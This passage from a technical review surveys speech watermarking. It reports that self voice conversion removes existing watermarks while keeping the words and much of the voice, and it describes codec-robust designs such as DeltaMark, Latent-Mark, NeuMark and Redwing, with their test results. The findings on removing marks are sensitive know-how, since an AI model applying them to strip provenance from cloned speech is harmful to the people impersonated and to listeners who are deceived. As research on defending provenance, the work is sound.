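Voice conversion normally makes one person's speech sound like another person's. The model separates a recording into the words, the speaker's voice and, in some models, the rise and fall of the pitch. It then combines the words with the target voice and generates a new waveform. In self voice conversion, the target is the original speaker, so the output should sound much like the input, but the model generates it from a description of the speech that was not designed to preserve the waveform's fine detail.

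Özer and colleagues used two such models. The simpler one, kNN-VC, turns each short frame of speech into a vector with WavLM, a network that has learned general features of speech from large amounts of audio. For each frame, it finds the most similar frames in a reference recording of the target speaker, averages them and passes the result to a vocoder. A watermark in the original can affect only which reference frames are selected, much as a watermark can get through a codec's quantizer only by changing what it selects. The other model, RVC, encodes the words with a similar network and tracks the pitch separately.

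Both voice conversion models removed all five watermarks, reducing bit accuracy to between 46% and 51%, about what guessing would give. Even Timbre and VoiceMark failed, though both had withstood the vocoders and VoiceMark was designed to survive voice cloning. kNN-VC ends with a version of HiFi-GAN, and HiFi-GAN alone had preserved 99% of Timbre's bits, so the loss probably happens earlier, when the model reduces the speech to words and voice.

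AudioSeal's marks had probably become undetectable, since its detection rate fell to 3% after HiFi-GAN alone in the 2025 test. Bit accuracy at chance does not prove this, because AudioSeal detects a mark separately from reading its message.

The study did not include WavMark. In 2025 tests, all five vocoders removed WavMark's watermarks, and voice conversion ends with the same kind of step, so the watermarks probably would not survive that either. Özer and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Wen and colleagues that also found voice conversion particularly harmful to watermarks.

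### Is it still the same voice?

Self voice conversion is a serious threat only if the result still passes for the original speaker. The evidence is strongest that conversion preserves the words. A speech recogniser got 11.4% of words wrong on the original recordings, 11.5% after kNN-VC and 12.0% after RVC. The speech probably sounds natural as well. UTMOS, a network that predicts listeners' ratings from 1 to 5, gave the originals 4.15, kNN-VC 3.94 and RVC 4.19.

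Özer and colleagues separately measured how well the speaker's identity was preserved, finding a speaker similarity of 0.86 for kNN-VC and 0.75 for RVC. They conclude that both models preserve the voice convincingly.

The figures are consistent with that conclusion but do not establish it. The only reference value is 1.0, the score of a recording compared with itself. Two genuine recordings of one person would also score below 1, because people never say things in exactly the same way twice. If such pairs typically score 0.75, RVC has preserved the voice by this measure, but if they score 0.9, RVC has changed it noticeably. The study gives no scores for genuine pairs or for pairs of different speakers, and it includes no listening test.

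How much this matters depends on who is listening. A rough likeness may convince a stranger who hears a converted clip of a politician, so 0.75 could be enough. But a relative on the phone or a bank's automated voice check might detect a difference that doesn't show up in the averages.

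## How to build a watermark that survives, and how well it works

Designers have tried three ways to put watermarks into the parts of the audio that codecs keep: training against neural codecs, changing a codec's latent representation, and steering a speech generator as it selects its output. All three approaches outperform AudioSeal and WavMark against some codecs, but none works against every codec.

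### Training against codecs

Codec augmentation puts a neural codec between the embedder and the detector during training. Training improves the embedder by calculating how a small change in its output would affect the detector's errors. But the codec's quantizer rounds its input, so a small change usually leaves the quantizer's output the same, and the calculation doesn't show how to improve the embedder. The usual workaround, the straight-through estimator, rounds as normal but ignores the rounding when calculating the effect of a change.

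RAW-Bench's retraining had brought only modest gains against neural codecs. In a November 2026 study from Aalto University and Japan's National Institute of Informatics, Juvela asked whether the choice of codec matters. The embedder was a version of DAC whose decoder learned to add a zero-bit mark to the speech it generates. The embedder and the detector were both trained to reduce the same error:

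(1 − d(C(x)))² + d(C(x_w))²

Here *x* is the original clip, *x_w* the marked clip, *C* the codec used in training and *d* the detector's score, which should be 1 for unmarked audio and 0 for marked audio. Seven models differed only in *C*. One was trained without a codec, five with one codec each, and one with a codec chosen at random between Mimi and SNAC. The table gives detection rates for the six models trained with codecs, measured on 1,000 clips of audiobook speech at a 1% false alarm rate. None of the six was trained with NanoCodec.

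| Codec in the test | EnCodec-trained | DAC-trained | SpeechTokenizer-trained | Mimi-trained | SNAC-trained | Mimi- and SNAC-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 89.2% | 95.8% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 96.8% |
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 99.7% | 5.7% | 22.4% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 97.9% |
| DAC, 8 kbps | 6.8% | 99.8% | 63.6% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 98.0% |
| SpeechTokenizer, 4 kbps | 2.2% | 2.0% | 98.9% | 28.1% | 57.0% | 62.6% |
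| NanoCodec, 1.89 kbps | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.4% | 73.7% | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| Mimi, 1.1 kbps | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 96.7% | 45.0% | 83.6% |
| SNAC, 0.98 kbps | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 96.8% | 80.0% |
| Three random codecs in a row | 5.0% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 24.4% | 21.9% |

When the model was trained only on EnCodec, its watermarks survived EnCodec and almost nothing else. Its detector even missed most marks in clips that had not passed through any codec, probably because it had received only EnCodec's output during training. Training on Mimi and SNAC together gave 98% detection under both EnCodec and DAC, although neither was used in training.

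The low bitrates of Mimi and SNAC may explain this. Mimi encodes a second of speech in 1,100 bits and EnCodec uses 6,000, so EnCodec probably keeps whatever Mimi keeps. But a watermark trained on EnCodec can rely on detail that Mimi discards.

But bitrate cannot be the whole explanation. Mimi and SNAC have nearly the same bitrate, yet only 2.3% of the marks trained on Mimi survived SNAC. SpeechTokenizer also removed most of them, even though its bitrate is almost four times Mimi's. The codecs also differ in what they were trained to preserve and how they divide up time, so one codec's compressed version of the audio can keep a mark that another's loses. The study did not train marks on one codec at several bitrates, which would have isolated the effect of bitrate.

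The broader protection had little effect on sound quality. When 26 listeners compared marked clips with the originals on a scale from −3 to 3, the model trained on Mimi and SNAC averaged −0.09, with a margin of error of 0.30. But under Mimi and SNAC themselves, it did worse than the models trained on either one alone. Reverberation cut its detection rate to 25%, compared with 82% for AudioSeal and 100% for WavMark. Its training included no reverberation, so training on a wider mix of distortions might help.

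Repeated codec passes are even harder for a watermark to survive. Lee and colleagues tested CRAW, another 2026 post-hoc watermark trained on neural codecs, on speech from the dialogue model Moshi. The detector found 99.7% of the marks after eight passes through 24 kHz DAC and 39% after eight through EnCodec at 6 kbps. Four passes through Mimi removed every mark. CRAW also lowered the predicted opinion score by more than 0.2 points on each of the three speech generators they tested.

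### Changing the latent representation

A designer who knows what a codec keeps can put the mark there directly. DeltaMark, from Brulec and colleagues, encodes a recording with EnCodec, adds a fixed pattern to the latent representation and decodes the sum:

x_w = D(z + Δz)

Here *z* is the latent representation of the original, *D* is EnCodec's decoder and *Δz* is the pattern. A small network computes *Δz* from a 16-bit message alone, so the same message produces the same pattern in every recording. The embedder skips the quantizer. Training leaves EnCodec unchanged and adjusts only the network that makes the pattern and the one that reads the message.

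To see why the marks last, Brulec and colleagues measured how much of the pattern returns when EnCodec encodes the marked audio again. They encoded marked and unmarked output, subtracted one latent representation from the other to get the recovered change *Δz′*, and computed:

⟨Δz′, Δz⟩ / ‖Δz‖²

A value of 1 means the full change came back, and 0 means nothing came back in its direction. After EnCodec at 24 kbps, the value was 0.458 for the learned patterns and 0.242 for random patterns of the same size. Shuffling a learned pattern in time lowered the value only slightly, to 0.416, but shuffling it among the 128 numbers in each frame lowered it to 0.246, about the same as for a random pattern. The network had therefore learned which of those numbers EnCodec preserves well.

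Even without rounding, the learned patterns scored only 0.528, so at this bitrate most of the loss comes from decoding and re-encoding rather than from the quantizer.

DeltaMark's choice of location gives it much of its strength, even without codec augmentation. A version trained only on ordinary distortions such as noise and filtering still had a detection rate of 90.5% after EnCodec at 6 kbps. Juvela's model also generated its marked speech with a codec's decoder, but when trained without codec augmentation, its detection rate after DAC was 1.4%. This suggests that producing the audio with a codec is not enough to make a watermark survive, although the two training recipes differed in other ways too.

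With codec training, DeltaMark outlasted AudioSeal under most EnCodec settings:

| Processing | DeltaMark detection | AudioSeal detection | DeltaMark full messages | AudioSeal full messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 24 kbps, once | 99.9% | 100% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| EnCodec, 24 kbps, four times | 89.3% | 11.2% | 24.6% | 0.6% |
| EnCodec, 6 kbps, once | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% | 0.1% |
| DAC, 9 codebooks | 99.5% | 91.0% | 76.1% | 89.9% |
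| TiCodec | 6.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The detection figures make DeltaMark look somewhat better than it is. After four EnCodec passes, its detector flagged 2.8% of unmarked clips while AudioSeal's flagged none, so AudioSeal could have detected more marked clips with a lower threshold. White noise raised DeltaMark's false alarms to 15%. The result under TiCodec is a more serious limit, because it shows that other codecs may not preserve a direction that EnCodec preserves.

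DeltaMark also replaces the recording with EnCodec's version, which lowers the quality before any mark is added. The mark then lowers ViSQOL only slightly, to 4.29, but lowers PESQ from 3.89 to 3.32.

Latent-Mark avoids this problem by keeping the original waveform and adding a small change *δ* to it. Chen and colleagues choose *δ* so that a codec's latent representation shifts along a chosen direction *v*. For a clip of *L* frames with quantized latent vectors *z_t*, the detector computes the average position along that direction:

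p(s) = (1/L) Σ ⟨z_t, v⟩

The embedder adjusts *δ* over 150 steps to raise *p*(*s* + *δ*) to a target, while a limit on the size of *δ* keeps it quiet. The target is well above the detection threshold to leave a margin for the part of the mark that the codec removes. The mark is zero-bit, and the embedder has to repeat the optimisation for every recording.

In the main version, *v* runs between the centres of two clusters of codebook entries. Chen and colleagues treat it as a secret key, but anyone can compute clusters from a public codebook, so a random direction would be easier to keep secret.

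A joint version optimises *δ* against several codecs at once to avoid depending on one. It divides each codec's error by that codec's typical error on unmarked audio so that no single codec dominates. The detector uses the median of the codecs' scores.

On LibriSpeech, 81% of the single-codec marks survived the 24 kHz version of SNAC, which the embedder had optimised against, compared with 5% of AudioSeal's marks. Chen and colleagues also tested the 44 kHz version of SNAC, the 48 kHz version of EnCodec and the 24 kHz version of DAC. On two speech collections, between 97.5% and 100% of the single-codec marks survived each of them.

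These percentages count only marks that had survived the first SNAC test. On LibriSpeech, they imply that at least 79% of all marked clips would survive. That is a strong result for codecs that the embedder had not used, but the paper does not report how often unmarked clips trigger the detector after a codec. On clean audio, the single-codec version had false-alarm rates of up to 9%, and the joint version up to 20%, so these survival rates are not comparable with detection rates at 1% false alarms.

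The evidence for joint optimisation is also weaker than Chen and colleagues suggest. In their results, the single-codec version equalled or beat every joint version in 11 of 15 comparisons, although they conclude that joint optimisation improves transfer if the set of codecs includes a relative of the one under test. Joint versions that included less closely related codecs did worst, with survival as low as 44% on speech.

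NeuMark, from Wu and colleagues, spreads a 16-bit message over all eight codebook levels of SpeechTokenizer. Its better variant kept nearly every bit after the audio passed through either of two versions of DAC not used in training. After WavTokenizer, which has only one codebook, it kept 54% of the bits, close to chance. Like DeltaMark, NeuMark passes the recording through a codec, which lowers its quality.

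That loss disappears if a codec was going to produce the speech anyway. *NeuMark-Native* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) applies the same idea inside a speech generator, changing its codec representation just before the decoder turns it into sound. The predicted opinion score was 3.63 with the mark and 3.66 without. With false alarms limited to 0.1%, a tenth of the usual rate, the average detection rate over nine settings of EnCodec, DAC and SNAC was 60.5% on LibriTTS, an audiobook collection, compared with 44.5% for AudioSeal. On a second collection, the rates were 49.0% and 42.2%.

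### Marking a speech generator's tokens

Many speech generators, like text generators, produce a sequence of tokens. Each token identifies an entry in a codebook, and a codec's decoder turns the sequence into sound. Developers can therefore adapt text watermarks to speech. The green-list method, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, makes a secret subset of tokens slightly more likely during generation. The detector checks whether a text contains more of these tokens than expected by chance.

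Audio, unlike text, does not preserve its tokens exactly. The detector has to encode the sound again to recover them, and codecs are trained to reproduce sound, not their own tokens. Small differences between the decoded waveform and what the tokens described can move a latent vector across the boundary to a neighbouring codebook entry. With residual quantization, a changed entry also alters the error that later codebooks encode. In tests with Mimi, 72% of tokens in the first codebook returned unchanged, compared with 39% in the second and 17% in the eighth.

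Milis, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Tokens*, calculated how this weakens a green-list mark. If the list does not depend on earlier tokens, the expected share of green tokens that the detector sees is:

γ + r(g − γ)

Here *γ* is the green share in unmarked audio, *g* is the green share the generator produced, and *r* is the chance that a token returns unchanged. The formula assumes that a changed token is green only by chance. Suppose the mark raises the green share from 25% to 50%, but only a quarter of the tokens return unchanged. The green share at the detector is then 31%. Because the excess over 25% has shrunk to a quarter of its original size, the detector needs 16 times as many tokens for equally strong evidence. If the green list also depends on the previous token, both tokens have to return unchanged, and the share falls to about 27%.

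When a codec changes a token, it usually replaces it with one of a few that sound similar. Milis and colleagues therefore group tokens that the codec often confuses and put whole groups on the green list, so a swap within a group doesn't affect detection. Lee and colleagues found that, at its nominal 1% threshold, this method flagged almost all unmarked speech from Moshi as watermarked. The method's developers confirmed the problem.

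Redwing, which Lee and colleagues published in September 2026, gives each token a number instead of assigning it to a group. They passed 20 hours of speech through the codec and counted how often each token replaced each other token. They then looked for ways *φ* of assigning numbers to tokens that keep this sum small:

½ Σ W_ij (φ(i) − φ(j))²

*W_ij* is the average of how often token *i* replaces token *j* and how often *j* replaces *i*. The sum is small if tokens that often replace each other have similar numbers. The method excludes the trivial solution of giving every token the same number, which could not carry a signal. It combines the 16 best remaining solutions into two functions, *g* for embedding and *h* for detection.

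During generation, a secret key supplies a sign *b*, either +1 or −1, for each frame and codebook. The generator adds *δ·b·g*(*i*) to the score of token *i*, where *δ* sets the strength of the mark. A positive sign makes tokens with high numbers more likely, and a negative sign makes tokens with low numbers more likely. The detector encodes the audio, looks up *h* for each token it recovers and checks whether the values rise and fall with the secret signs. If the codec replaces a token numbered 0.9 with one numbered 0.8, almost all the evidence remains.

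Lee and colleagues let Redwing alter Moshi's choices no more than an ordinary green list did. After eight passes through Mimi, the detection rate was 80.7% for Redwing and 8.3% for the green list. Retraining Mimi to preserve more tokens did not help the green list. Replacing Redwing's map of substitutions with random directions lowered its detection rate to 52.3%, so the map accounts for much of the gain. The map helps less when another codec makes different substitutions. After eight passes through the 16 kHz version of DAC, Redwing detected 34% of clips with the map and 46% with random directions.

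Redwing lowered the predicted opinion score for Moshi's speech from 3.15 to 3.05, about as much as the green list did. Redwing also needs enough speech to accumulate evidence. After eight Mimi passes, it detected every answer longer than 12 seconds but only 40% of those lasting 3 to 4 seconds.

A bigger restriction is that only someone who controls the generator can add such a mark. It cannot protect an existing recording, and anyone running an open model can leave it out. The detector also has to divide the audio into the same frames as the generator did. Cutting a clip in half reduced Redwing's detection rate on Moshi to 2%, while Timbre and CRAW still reached 100%.

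Post-hoc marks also do better when a codec keeps the waveform nearly intact. After eight passes through the 24 kHz version of DAC, AudioSeal's detection rate was 100% and Redwing's was 64%. Lee and colleagues suggest using both kinds of mark on the same speech, but they did not test how the two interact.

### What is known about voice conversion

The studies of Juvela's models, DeltaMark, Latent-Mark, Redwing and both versions of NeuMark contain no test against voice conversion. Juvela's models were not tested against vocoders or denoisers either. NeuMark-Native uses voice cloning only to make the speech that it marks.

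The closest evidence on latent watermarks is discouraging. VoiceMark, which uses SpeechTokenizer's latent representation as NeuMark does, failed under self voice conversion. But VoiceMark leaves the first codebook level, which mainly carries the words, unmarked. NeuMark marks that level too, and some of its mark might survive because voice conversion has to preserve the words.

Redwing has come closest to being tested against voice conversion. Lee and colleagues rebuilt it for CosyVoice3, a text-to-speech model that can also resynthesise a recording. The model reduces the speech to tokens, then generates it again in the voice of a sample clip. In this test the sample was the recording itself, which makes the process closely resemble self voice conversion. After eight passes, the detection rate was still 84.7%. However, the watermark was in the same tokens that CosyVoice3 uses to describe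 speech. kNN-VC and RVC, the converters that defeated VoiceMark, describe speech with other networks and need not preserve those tokens.
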